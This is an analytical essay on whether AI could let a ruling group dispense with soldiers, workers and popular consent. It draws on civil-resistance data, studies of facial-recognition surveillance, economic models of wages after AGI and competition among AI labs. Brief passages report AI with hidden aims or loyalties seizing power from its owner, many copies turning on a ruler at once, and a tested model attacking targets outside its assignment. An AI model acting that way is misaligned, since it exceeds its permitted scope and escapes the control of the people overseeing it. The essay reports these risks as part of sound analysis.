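People remember the Manila campaign because it ended well, but measuring how often such campaigns succeed requires counting the failures too. Erica Chenoweth began doing so expecting violence to be more effective, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019). Chenoweth and Maria Stephan spent two years collecting data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They defined a campaign as a series of organised, repeated public actions directed at a target to achieve a goal, which excludes single riots.

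*Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article by Stephan and Chenoweth, reported that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns had succeeded, against 26% of violent ones. Part of their explanation is defection, when soldiers or officials withdraw their support from the government, for instance by disobeying orders. Soldiers defect more readily to unarmed movements because shooting unarmed people has worse political and personal consequences, and because a soldier who surrenders to an armed group may be killed by it. Repressing unarmed people also tends to backfire by bringing more of them into the streets.

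Stephan and Chenoweth add that this effect may be weaker when a movement and its opponents differ in religion, language or culture. Bahrain fits their suggestion. Its Sunni monarchy has long recruited policemen and soldiers from Sunni communities abroad, and in 2011 it crushed a nonviolent movement supported mostly by the Shia majority. Even without machines, a government can make its forces less likely to refuse orders by recruiting people who have little sympathy for the protesters.

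Chenoweth later extended the count to 2019, for a total of 628 campaigns, of which 565 had ended. A campaign counts as successful if it brought down a government or won independence for a territory within a year of its peak. The figures below come from Chenoweth (2020), *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*.

| | Nonviolent | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
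| Failed, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
| Succeeded, since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

It is harder to say how much of the success came from defections. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the book that followed the article, Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) find that bigger campaigns are more likely to win over a government's supporters, including members of the military, and that this helps them succeed. They issued an erratum and corrected tables for the book in April 2026, so anyone quoting its older estimates of these effects should check them first. Even a correct estimate would probably overstate the power of refusal, since if Singh is right that officers join the side they expect to win, some defect because a campaign is already succeeding.

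Nonviolent campaigns succeeded up to 65% of the time in the 1990s, but their success rate has fallen steeply since 2010. Chenoweth considers whether governments have learned to defend themselves, for example by infiltrating movements and provoking them into violence, but puts more of the blame on the movements. The average campaign in the 1990s involved 2.7% of the population at its peak, compared with only 1.3% since 2010. Movements have also relied too heavily on demonstrations, which disrupt a government less than general strikes do.

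If Chenoweth is right, machines have contributed little to the decline, and better-organised movements could reverse it. But the record includes only campaigns that got under way. If a government stopped people from gathering at all, there would be no failed campaign to count, and its soldiers would never face an order they might refuse.

### Surveillance before the crowd forms

The study of Chinese facial recognition that Carvalho cites, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), offers some evidence that AI can do this. It links 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020 to a database of almost three million government contracts. It then compares each prefecture (a large administrative district) with itself over time, while accounting for nationwide changes.

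Where unrest was one standard deviation higher, the police and other security agencies bought about 0.20 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, which suggests that officials were reacting to unrest rather than anticipating it. Beraja and colleagues checked the estimate using only unrest that they could predict from local weather on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China, because weather should affect purchases only through unrest. The estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

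It is harder to tell whether the technology works, because places with more unrest buy more of it. A simple comparison could make surveillance seem to cause protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether good weather for protests led to less unrest in prefectures that already owned more of the technology, and found that it did. An increase of one standard deviation in facial-recognition AI reduced the weather's effect by a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced it by half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools also made no clear difference, so the result probably does not reflect better local government in general.

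Unlike the weather, the purchases were not close to random, so a prefecture that invested heavily in facial recognition may also have tightened control in other ways. Beraja and colleagues did find much the same result after allowing for police hiring. Their main estimate is also statistically fragile, since in two of four versions it meets only the weaker conventional test of significance. The data on unrest come from news reports in a country that censors its press, and almost half of the events were threats, such as a threat to boycott, which are milder than a street protest. Beraja and colleagues state that they do not claim China owes its stability mainly to AI.

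As a secondary result, they found that police departments hired fewer people a year after buying facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. An analyst who sees a match on a screen has less occasion to sympathise with a protester than a patrol officer who sees a neighbour on the way to a protest. Facial recognition thus reduced both the number of people the police needed and their contact with the people they watched, even though machines could not yet make arrests.

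### How much is automated in late 2026

Watching people is the most automated part of repression. Cameras can pick a face out of a crowd, and language models can sort through more messages than any secret police force could hire people to read. Officials still decide whom to arrest, and police still make the arrests.

Weapons are partly automated. For decades, some warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a person's command. In the war in Ukraine, cheap drones do much of the killing, and some can complete an attack after jamming cuts the link to their operator. But destroying a vehicle is much simpler than controlling a city, which requires clearing streets, searching flats, guarding prisoners and telling a rioter from a frightened bystander. No government is known to have machines that can do all of this. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots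 cost $18 an hour to run and could fall below $1 with mass production, but even cheap robots would be of little use to a ruler until they could do a soldier's work.

Machines also depend on people. Drone units need technicians to arm and repair their aircraft, drivers to bring batteries and spare parts, and factories with long chains of suppliers. Commanders choose where to send the drones and what counts as a target. All these people have some power to threaten rulers by refusing to work, and a walkout by the technicians might ground a fleet sooner than a protest would.

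But technicians may be less likely to refuse than soldiers. A ruler can pay a few hundred technicians far more each than he could pay a hundred thousand soldiers, and can pick them for their loyalty. They may also not know what they are helping to do. Tadiar could see the nuns in front of his vehicles, whereas someone who charges batteries in a hangar may hear about the target on the news. The majority could therefore lose most of the protection that refusal gives them while a ruler still needs quite a lot of people.

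### What would still restrain a ruler

Even a ruler with obedient machines would have rivals. Dictators commonly divide their forces among an army, a presidential guard and a secret police so that none can stage a coup alone, and each force might get its own AI. Forethought thinks the danger is considerably greater if one developer is far ahead of the rest, because developers of similar strength could use their systems to monitor each other's. It still sees a serious risk with several developers.

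Such rivalry could stop one person from taking everything but still give the majority little. An agency that blocks a ruler usually does so for its own benefit. In Manila the rebel officers needed the crowd, because a few hundred soldiers could not have held the camps without it. Rebels with their own drones might have fought Marcos without involving the public.

Foreign governments can threaten a ruler with sanctions or war, or offer him a way out, as the United States did for Marcos. They can also help a ruler stay in power, as Saudi Arabia did when it sent troops to Bahrain in 2011. Chenoweth concludes that the success of nonviolent movements has depended much more on mass participation and defections than on what foreign governments did. If AI made defections rare, foreign pressure would have to restrain or remove rulers largely on its own, which it has seldom done. Forethought also fears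 that rapid progress in AI could make one country so dominant that no other state could restrain its rulers.

Doubts about AI's obedience may be a stronger restraint. The argument as a whole sets them aside, but a ruler who dismisses his guards has to trust his machines with his life. Forethought warns that AI with hidden aims of its own might help him to power and then take it from him. He should also worry about hidden loyalties, because the machines might really obey whoever trained them, and he may have no way to check. Thousands of copies of one AI system could also turn on him in the same second, whereas human guards tend to desert hesitantly and a few at a time, as Singh's work would suggest.

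A prudent ruler who doubted his military AI would keep some human soldiers to guard against it, and those soldiers would have some leverage over him. Laws and safeguards that made the AI refuse unlawful orders would give him more reason to doubt it, for as long as they lasted. But engineers are trying to make AI more reliable and to detect hidden aims in it, for good reasons unrelated to coups. The more they succeed, the less reason a ruler will have to keep the soldiers.

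## The view that a rich and secure elite would still provide for everyone

Optimists think everyone else could still live well if engineers build AI that lets a ruler dismiss his last soldiers without fear. The ruler would be so rich that he could keep billions of people in comfort for a sum he would hardly notice, and so safe that he would gain nothing by mistreating them. A mild preference for other people to live well would be enough, even if he were not a good man.

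### What comfort for everyone would cost

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay later included in modified form in *The Intelligence Curse*, is mainly a warning, but it contains a calculation that supports the optimistic view. Suppose American billionaires spent 1% of their wealth on people in other countries. If their wealth doubled 16 times, measured by how much it could buy of what people need, that 1% could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. Today, 1% of their roughly $6 trillion would be $60 billion, or $7.50 for each of eight billion people. Sixteen doublings multiply that by 65,536, to about $490,000 each.

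How long this takes depends on growth. An economy that doubled every six months would get there in eight years, while one that grew by 3% a year would need about 375. If the billionaires gave 0.1% instead of 1%, they would reach the same level after only three or four more doublings. The optimistic view therefore assumes that rulers will give away some of their wealth, and that the share they give will not shrink as fast as their wealth grows. It also assumes that food, land and energy will become cheap along with everything else, which may not happen if the ruling group wants the same land and energy for its machines.

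According to the essay itself, states would find it hard to pay a basic income to foreigners, so people's comfort might depend on whether their country of birth had captured the wealth from AI. Even in a rich country, people would stay comfortable only as long as the state or the owners of the AI remained benevolent.

### Why a secure ruler might be kinder

Autocrats censor and torture partly to hold on to power. 80,000 Hours points out that leaders who were certain of keeping power forever would have no rational reason to do either, although spite or fanaticism might still move them. It lists this as a reason for hope but doesn't find it very convincing. *State Repression and Political Order*, Christian Davenport's 2007 review of research on repression, supports part of the argument. It found that governments almost always respond to domestic challenges with repression. If threats cause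 repression, fewer threats should mean less of it. But no government on record has been free of all threats, so nobody has observed how a perfectly safe one behaves.

Some optimists add that dictators do much of their harm through ignorance. In 1959 Alexei Larionov, the Communist Party chief of Ryazan, a region south-east of Moscow, promised to triple its meat deliveries within a year. Officials met the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock and by buying meat elsewhere. The next year production collapsed, and Larionov killed himself. A truthful AI adviser could have told Soviet leaders how officials were meeting the target.

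Dictators do not always want to hear that their policies are failing, and an obedient AI would correct a ruler's mistakes only if he let it. In 1959 the Chinese defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao Zedong about the failures of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's drive to industrialise the countryside. Mao dismissed him and pressed on, and the famine killed tens of millions of people.

### The aristocrats who lost power and stayed rich

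Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, has argued that a group can lose power relative to others without becoming poorer. His main example is the aristocracy during the industrial revolution. Aristocrats lost influence as a class, but their living standards did not necessarily fall, because the economy was growing and manufacturers could get richer without making landowners poorer. Barnett was writing about people losing power to AI systems, but the comparison applies at least as well to people losing power to a human ruling group.

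He adds that people without jobs could live off their property, as pensioners do. He also observes that any individual today is helpless against the rest of society, yet people seldom fear that society will rob them, because the law protects them.

The British aristocracy did well for a long time because it owned things that the new industrialists wanted and had to pay for. Many landowners grew richer from the coal under their fields or from the cities that spread across them. Most people, however, own very little. The poorest half of the world's adults hold about 2% of its wealth, so they would have little to live on without wages. For this reason, some proposals would give everyone a share in AI companies before any loss of wages.

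Barnett's point about the law also depends on who is weak. A court can protect one person from everyone else because many other people want the same protection and would resist losing it. If the majority were weak, it could not count on that support. Russia's nobles had legal title to their estates until 1917, when the Bolsheviks abolished it by a single decree. The British case is therefore reason for optimism only if the ruling group keeps respecting property it could take.

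### Owners who need customers

An elite might also share its wealth for selfish reasons, since companies need customers who can afford their products. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) examines whether owners who held all political power and cared only about profit would pay people a basic income to keep them as customers.

In Saint-Paul's model, people buy one unit of each good, in order of need, until their money runs out. Anyone can make any good by an old method. For each good, one person, whom Saint-Paul calls an oligarch, also owns a cheaper modern method. This method requires a fixed staff of skilled workers, so it is profitable only if enough people buy the good. The oligarch charges what the good would cost under the old method and keeps the difference.

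AI then replaces the skilled staff. This cuts the oligarchs' costs, but it also eliminates skilled wages, and with them the middle class that bought more sophisticated products. Many oligarchs who make those products lose their customers, while those who make necessities gain.

The oligarchs can respond by taxing profits and paying the proceeds to all workers equally. Let *l* be what a worker earns from unskilled labour, *c* the price of each good (which is also its cost under the old method), *n* its cost under the modern method, and *t* the tax rate. A worker who receives a basic income *z* can buy (*l* + *z*) / *c* goods. Each of these brings an oligarch a profit of *c* − *n*, of which the government takes the share *t*. The budget balances when the tax collected per worker equals *z*, and solving for *z* gives

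goods each worker buys = *l* / [*c*(1 − *t*) + *nt*].

The table uses invented values: *l* = 1,000, *c* = 10 and *n* = 5.

| Per worker | No tax | 40% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | 0 | 250 |
| Total income | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Goods bought | 100 | 125 |
| Profit on each good after tax | 5 | 3 |
| All oligarchs' profit after tax | 500 | 375 |

The oligarch who makes the 125th good sells nothing without the tax and earns 3 per worker with it. If he alone set policy, he would choose a tax of exactly 40%, because his customers couldn't afford his product at a lower rate and a higher rate would cost him money without increasing his sales. The oligarch who makes the 80th good would choose no tax, because everyone can already afford what he sells.

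The outcome therefore depends on which oligarchs get their way. Saint-Paul also considers a system in which they compete by bribing a policymaker. The policy that gives them the highest total profit then wins, and total profit is highest without any tax. In the example, the basic income costs the oligarchs 250 per worker. People spend all of it on 25 more goods, but half covers the cost of making those goods, so only 125 comes back as profit. The makers of necessities outbid the rest, and the basic income falls to zero.

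A weak state could prevent redistribution too. If the government could collect no more than 20% of profits, people could buy 111 goods at most. The maker of the 125th good might then prefer to ban AI, so that skilled workers kept their jobs and could still buy from him. Saint-Paul calls this policy post-Fordism and likens it to Henry Ford's decision to pay higher wages. But Ford doubled pay to $5 a day in 1914 mainly because his workers could leave, and he wanted to reduce a staff turnover that had reached 370% a year.

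In Saint-Paul's model, the oligarchs still need people as workers as well as customers. Unskilled workers make the goods, and the basic income is proportional to what they earn. If machines took that work too and *l* fell to zero, the formula would give a basic income of zero at any tax rate below 100%. The oligarchs in the model are also too few to support mass production by their own purchases. If they could sell one another robots, chips and spacecraft, they could keep their industries running without the public.

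A ruling group that hands out money and takes it back as payment for goods has given the goods away. One oligarch can gain from the handouts because the others pay most of the tax that funds them. A single ruler who owned every company would gain nothing from them, and would have only goodwill as a reason to continue them.

### How much people give when nobody makes them

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade was one of the most expensive cases of a powerful state acting for people who could do nothing for it in return. The Africans it protected had no votes in Britain and posed no threat to it. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimate that the campaign cost Britain about 1.8% of national income a year from 1807 to 1867, including losses to its sugar colonies as well as naval patrols. About 5,000 Britons also died.

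This is impressive evidence that a state can make large sacrifices for outsiders. But Kaufmann and Pape attribute the policy largely to religious reformers whose support governments needed to stay in office, so it was partly a concession to people at home. British goodwill was also selective. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it voted £20 million in compensation to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

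Rich countries today give much less than the 3% that the earlier illustration assumed a ruling group would concede out of goodwill. In 2024 the members of the OECD's aid committee gave 0.33% of their combined national income, down from 0.37% the year before, and the OECD expected a further fall of 9 to 17% in 2025. Only four countries met the United Nations target of 0.7%. These figures also overstate generosity, since governments use aid to win allies and spend some of it on refugees at home.

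The history of aid gives more support to the optimistic view. In the early 1960s donors gave about 0.5% of their income. That share has since fallen by about a third, to 0.33%, but donors have become several times richer, so the amount they give has grown considerably. If a ruling group behaved similarly, people outside it would receive more as it grew richer, even if it gave a smaller share of its income. But 0.33% has not been enough to end extreme poverty, and the calculation about billionaires works only because it assumes far more growth than these donors have had.

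Experiments can separate goodwill from the effects of alliances and elections. In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. Christoph Engel's *Dictator Games* (2011) combined 616 versions of the experiment from 129 papers. On average, the dictators gave away 28% of the money. About 36% gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything. Most people, then, will give something to a stranger who cannot reward or punish them, but a large minority will not.

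Giving in dictator games depends on what else the dictator can do. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007), the proportion of dictators who gave anything fell from 71% to 10% when they could also take up to $5 from the other person. A ruling group could also take from others, on a far greater scale.

Rulers also differ from typical people. *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite* (Raymond Fisman, Pamela Jakiela and colleagues, 2015) compared about 200 students at Yale Law School with about 1,000 people from a national survey panel. The school's graduates include two American presidents and many judges and senators. Each participant divided money with an anonymous stranger 50 times. A dollar given up sometimes brought the stranger several dollars and sometimes only a few cents, which let Fisman and colleagues distinguish how selfish participants were from how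 much they preferred the largest total to an equal split.

The Yale students gave less weight to the stranger than the wider panel did. About 80% of them cared more about increasing the total than about dividing it equally, compared with about half of the panel. A ruler with such preferences would favour the majority if he thought a dollar did more good for a poor person than for him, but would work against it if he thought a dollar spent on more machines would produce more than a dollar spent on people.

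It is hard to say how much of this applies to rulers. The sums in these games are small, and the players are usually strangers of similar standing who have done nothing to earn the money. In a meta-analysis of such experiments, Andrea Larney, Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay (2019) found that people give a slightly smaller share when more money is at stake. But even the largest of these sums is useful to the person who gives it up, whereas a ruler with more than he could ever spend would lose no comfort by giving. The bigger difference is probably that a student dividing $10 can easily imagine being the other student, while a ruler may not see himself in a billion people he has never met. The games are decent evidence that not everyone is purely selfish, but we cannot infer from them what percentage a ruler would give.

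### Who would hold the power, and what it might do to them

If rulers nevertheless resembled Engel's dictators, a single ruler drawn at random would have a 36% chance of giving nothing. If five people held power and each could give independently, the chance that none would give anything would be only 0.6%. *The value of moral diversity* makes a similar point with a toy model in which powerful people bid for resources in space. Most want only what is nearby, so distant galaxies stay cheap, and the few people with strong moral aims can buy a large share of them. One well-motivated person among several may therefore achieve a lot if the others are indifferent.

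But a larger group is also more likely to include someone cruel. If one person in a hundred enjoyed hurting others, a group of five would have about a 5% chance of including one. With so much wealth, a ruler could indulge even a slight desire to humiliate people at little sacrifice, just as another could indulge a slight desire to help them. If the group did include such a person, the majority's safety would depend on whether the kinder members could restrain them.

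People who gain absolute power would also not be a random sample. 80,000 Hours thinks that those willing to seize it would quite likely have other bad traits, though it allows that decent people might take control reluctantly because others are racing to build unsafe AI. The evidence from ordinary workplaces is weak. Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, combined studies of psychopathic traits and found a correlation of only 0.07 with becoming a leader. But overthrowing a government may require betraying colleagues and threatening to kill them, which office managers seldom have to do.

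Power might also change the people who hold it. Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder and colleagues tested this in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), using experiments with real money. Leaders decided how much they and their followers would earn, and could increase their own pay by making choices that reduced the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, the researchers varied how many followers and how many options leaders had. Leaders with more of either made more selfish choices. In a second experiment, with 240 participants, people who had scored well on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the experiment went on.

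The leaders in these experiments were in no danger from rivals or followers, yet having more power still made them more selfish. This is some evidence against the claim, made by some optimists, that fear of losing power corrupts rulers and that a secure ruler would grow kinder. But giving leaders more options may have made them more selfish partly because it gave them more ways to be selfish. The leaders also stood to gain money they could use, which would matter much less to someone who already owned nearly everything.

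A kind ruler eventually dies, and the successor may not be kind. Marcus Aurelius, who wrote philosophy about his duties to others, left the Roman Empire to his son Commodus, who had senators executed. If each succession had a 10% chance of bringing a dangerous ruler to power, the chance of at least one in ten successions would be about 65%. A later ruler could restore payments that a dangerous one had stopped, but could not undo killings.

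AI might solve the problem of heirs by carrying out a founder's wishes forever. 80,000 Hours warns that this would also make the founder's mistakes permanent, and asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Victorians or the Romans as permanent policy. Many Victorians believed they were governing their colonies for the good of the people who lived there. A ruling group with equally firm ideas about how others should live could provide generously for everyone and still do a great deal of harm.

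### Comfort at someone else's pleasure

Some philosophers think something would be wrong even if the rulers stayed kind and wise and never interfered. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) revives an old idea of freedom as the absence of a master. In Pettit's sense, one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not he ever does. A slave with a gentle master may never be beaten, but he is still a slave. He has to watch his master's moods and flatter him, because his comfort depends on the master staying gentle.

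The town of Pullman, near Chicago, gives some idea of what it can be like to depend on a rich provider. The railway-carriage manufacturer George Pullman built it for his workers in the 1880s, with sound brick houses, running water, parks and a library. He also decided who could rent the houses, refused to sell them, and kept out saloons. The economist Richard Ely, who visited in 1884, admired much of it but called it "benevolent, well-wishing feudalism". When business collapsed in 1893, Pullman cut wages by about a quarter but did not lower rents. His workers could strike, and did so the following year, but people living on the generosity of an elite made rich by AI would have no work to withhold.

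Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two of Pettit's critics, argue that freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere, not on whether they could. On their view, people would be about as free as anyone else under a ruler who could stop their income or tell them how to live but was certain never to do so. Pettit replies that people are not free if their choices depend on a master's good nature or on their own skill at pleasing him. Carter and Kramer would agree with Pettit that people lose freedom under a ruler who might well use his power against them, and people living on a ruler's payments could not be sure that he wouldn't.

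## The view that power over AI will stay widely spread

If no small group ever gained control of AI, nobody would have to depend on a ruler's goodwill. People who expect power to stay widely spread give three reasons. The first is that human work will keep its value, so employers will still have to bargain for it. The second is that competition and falling prices will make capable AI available to many people. The third is that organisations will adopt AI slowly, which will give legislatures, courts and unions decades to respond. These reasons are fairly independent, so the majority might keep real power even if one of them proved wrong.

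### Work for people who are worse at everything

The argument about work rests on comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one cannot do everything at once. Suppose an AI server can produce 100 chip designs or teach 20 lessons a day, while a person can produce one design or teach ten lessons.

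| In one day | Chip designs | or lessons | Designs given up for each lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI server | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The server is better at both tasks, but it could make five designs in the time it takes to teach one lesson. If the person teaches ten lessons, the server can use the half day this frees to make 50 more designs. The owner therefore gains by paying the person anything less than the value of 50 designs, and the person gains by accepting anything more than the value of one design.

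A popular objection is that advanced AI would be to people what people are to ants. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, mention the reply that even ants could offer a useful trade, because a far more capable being still has limited time. The main reason people do not hire ants is that nobody can explain a job to them.

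Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides can gain from a trade, but not that the person can live on what they receive. If better software let the server teach 200 lessons a day, the person's ten lessons would free only a twentieth of its day. The server could make five designs in that time, so the owner would give at most five designs for the lessons. An owner who also had to recruit, supervise and correct the person might not make the trade at all. Similarly, draught horses could still pull carts in 1950, but few did enough work to cover the cost of their feed.

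### A wage without leverage

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out how wages would develop in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI). (He has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.) He defines AGI as AI that can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. This includes physical work, which AI would do by controlling machines, and work that seems to need a human touch. An AI therapist, for example, might lack warmth, but it could know a patient perfectly, never tire and be available at any hour. It might, however, use so much computing power that hiring a human would be cheaper.

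Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs more and more of to keep growing, such as producing food and energy, moving goods, advancing science, policing and national defence. People also value supplementary work, but growth does not depend on it. His examples include hospitality, the arts, customer support, judicial work and possibly academic economics. As computing power grows without limit, AI comes to do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it too. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because automating it is never worth the cost.

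Restrepo explains why comparative advantage would not keep AI out of any essential work. In an economy that needed both designs and lessons, if servers made only designs and people taught all the lessons, designs would multiply while the number of lessons stayed fixed. Lessons would then become so valuable that owners would use some servers for teaching. In Ricardo's original example, only one of the two countries has to specialise. A large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price, and AI plays the role of that country in Restrepo's model.

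In the simplest version of the model, all work is bottleneck work and AI can already do all of it. Let *Q* be the economy's computing power, *H* the number of workers, *c* the computing power needed to replace one worker, and *A* the output from each unit of computing power. Then

output = *A* × (*Q* + *cH*)

wage = *A* × *c*

labour's share of income = *cH* / (*Q* + *cH*).

A worker earns what it would cost to replace him with computing power. That wage stays the same however rich the economy becomes, so labour's share falls towards zero. In the table, *A* and *c* are both 1 and there are 100 workers.

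| Computing power | Output | Total wages | Labour's share | Output lost if half the workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 | 100,100 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.05% |

The last column shows that workers can earn a positive wage without having leverage. A wage reflects what one worker adds, while leverage depends on how much the ruling group would lose if many workers stopped. Before AGI, labour and machines multiply each other's output. In a standard formula for this, with labour earning 60% of income, output falls by about a third if half the workers stop, and to zero if they all do. After AGI, the model adds the contributions of labour and machines together, and Restrepo writes that "we would not be missed." If everyone in the bottom row went on strike, the economy would lose a thousandth of its output.

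The kind of work people keep matters as well as the amount. AI takes over the work whose withdrawal would hurt most, and the only work left solely to people is work that others could do without for a while. Judges may be an exception. Restrepo classifies their work as supplementary because growth doesn't depend on it, but a court's refusal to approve an arrest can matter a great deal to a ruler.

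Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it, because workers could otherwise set up a zone without AI and earn what they used to. In an extension where AI also does science, his equations imply that wages keep rising as technology improves, even while labour's share of income shrinks toward zero. People could therefore grow richer from their own work and still lose nearly all the leverage their labour gives them.

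The zone without AI is less reliable than the proof implies. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if production also needs something scarce, such as land, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. He answers that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that people would own them anyway. But this would help other people little if the ruling group owned most of the land. The zone would also last only as long as the ruling group left it alone.

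Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, and that all the world's computers together perform about 10<sup>21</sup>. Eight billion brains would then have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. Brains and computers work so differently that this comparison is a poor guide to when AI will replace anyone, but it suggests that the bottom row of the table may be a long way off.

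### What the job figures show so far

Labour's share of American income is at a record low on two official measures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The bureau had earlier announced 52.8% for the second quarter, in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, but must have since revised that figure upwards. The share has averaged about 55.6% so far this decade, according to UA.News' *Labor’s share of US output falls to record 52.8%*. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that on the Commerce Department's broader measure, pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income, and that 2026 may become the only year since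 1929 in which workers received less than half.

Restrepo predicts both this direction and the rising pay that comes with it. The Tribune reports that real hourly compensation rose by 1.0% over the year while productivity rose by 2.1%. But profits can outgrow wages for many reasons unrelated to AI. A smaller foreign-born workforce could also explain why the number of hours worked stayed nearly flat. UA.News cites an estimate that this workforce has shrunk by 1.1 to 1.4 million since January 2025. A fall of two or three percentage points also leaves labour's share far above zero.

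The clearest sign of damage is among young workers. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But they found no widespread displacement of workers. Individual new graduates have little leverage, but if firms stop training them, there will be fewer experienced workers later. That might make the remaining experts harder to replace for some years, or give firms another reason to automate their work.

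Most American workers can still leave an employer who treats them badly. In September 2026 employers had about 7.5 million vacancies, and 3.4 million people quit their jobs. These figures are strong evidence that workers still have leverage, but much weaker evidence that they would keep it in an economy where AI can do the vacant jobs too.

### How AI reaches many hands

People without valuable work might still keep some power if they had good AI of their own. The market for it is competitive. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, a November 2026 column, observes that the lead among AI laboratories changes regularly and argues that even a laboratory whose AI could improve itself might stay only a month or two ahead. Staff move between companies and take ideas with them. That same month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of capabilities and came within three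 points of it on another, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. Google and the Chinese developer of Qwen also had new models out.

Open-weight models spread power further. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter a copy. A developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company that rents out its model can cut a customer off. *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?*, a September 2026 column in the Hindustan Times, puts the cost of the hardware for an advanced Chinese model at $300,000 and predicts that it will fall as developers adapt high-level features to run on laptops and phones. A university or a trade union could afford the present price, but few households could.

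Mint estimates that Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, have stayed only a few months behind the leading American ones. In late September, Claude Opus 5.5 led the testing firm Artificial Analysis's rankings with 58 points. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 points for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the best open-weight model in the comparison it cited. In *AI #197*, written in December, Mowshowitz still assumes that the closed American models have a large lead in capability.

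If AI progress speeds up, the leader's advantage can grow even while its rivals stay the same number of months behind. Suppose a rival is always six months behind. If the amount of work an AI system can do doubles every year, the leader's system can do 1.4 times as much as the rival's. If it doubles every four months, the leader's system can do 2.8 times as much, and if it doubles every month, 64 times as much. The argument that competition will keep power widely spread is therefore strong if AI improves at a steady pace, but much weaker if AI begins to speed up its own development.

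The number of copies of a model that each group can run matters too. A union with one $300,000 machine might have the same model as a government or a large company but run far fewer copies of it. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, which would buy about 2.4 million such machines. Stead and Hobbs report that three of those companies already control most of the world's AI computing capacity. Falling prices do not necessarily narrow this gap, because they also let the largest buyers run more copies.

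Wide access to AI would still put some pressure on a ruling group. Journalists could search leaked files in an afternoon, and small opposition parties could draft laws or check a budget without a large staff. Even AI less capable than the ruling group's could help many people find out what their government is doing and agree on a response. Whether they could enforce that response depends on how much automated force the ruling group has.

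### The best systems stay in fewer hands

Companies do not give everyone access to everything they build. In September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity risk under its own rules. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests, so a bank that subscribes to Astra gets much weaker cyber capabilities than a tester approved by OpenAI.

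Safety is a serious reason for the limit. A system that finds flaws in software helps attackers and defenders alike, but an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, and repairs take time. Giving defenders early access lets them fix the most important systems first. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release with the cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked to. By December, according to Mowshowitz, eight companies and the American government were urging a rapid change to new forms of encryption after recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Publishing the strongest models would distribute power more equally, but it would also give criminals these abilities before hospitals and water companies had prepared.

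Laboratories also use models that nobody outside can buy. According to Hindustan Times, the leading laboratories have been advertising since April that they hold back research models as too dangerous to release. OpenAI has published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, and Mint reports that they claim to settle 377 open questions. Outsiders could read the results but could not give the model their own problems. With this kind of exclusive access, which Forethought fears, a laboratory can use a model for AI research and extend its lead before releasing it.

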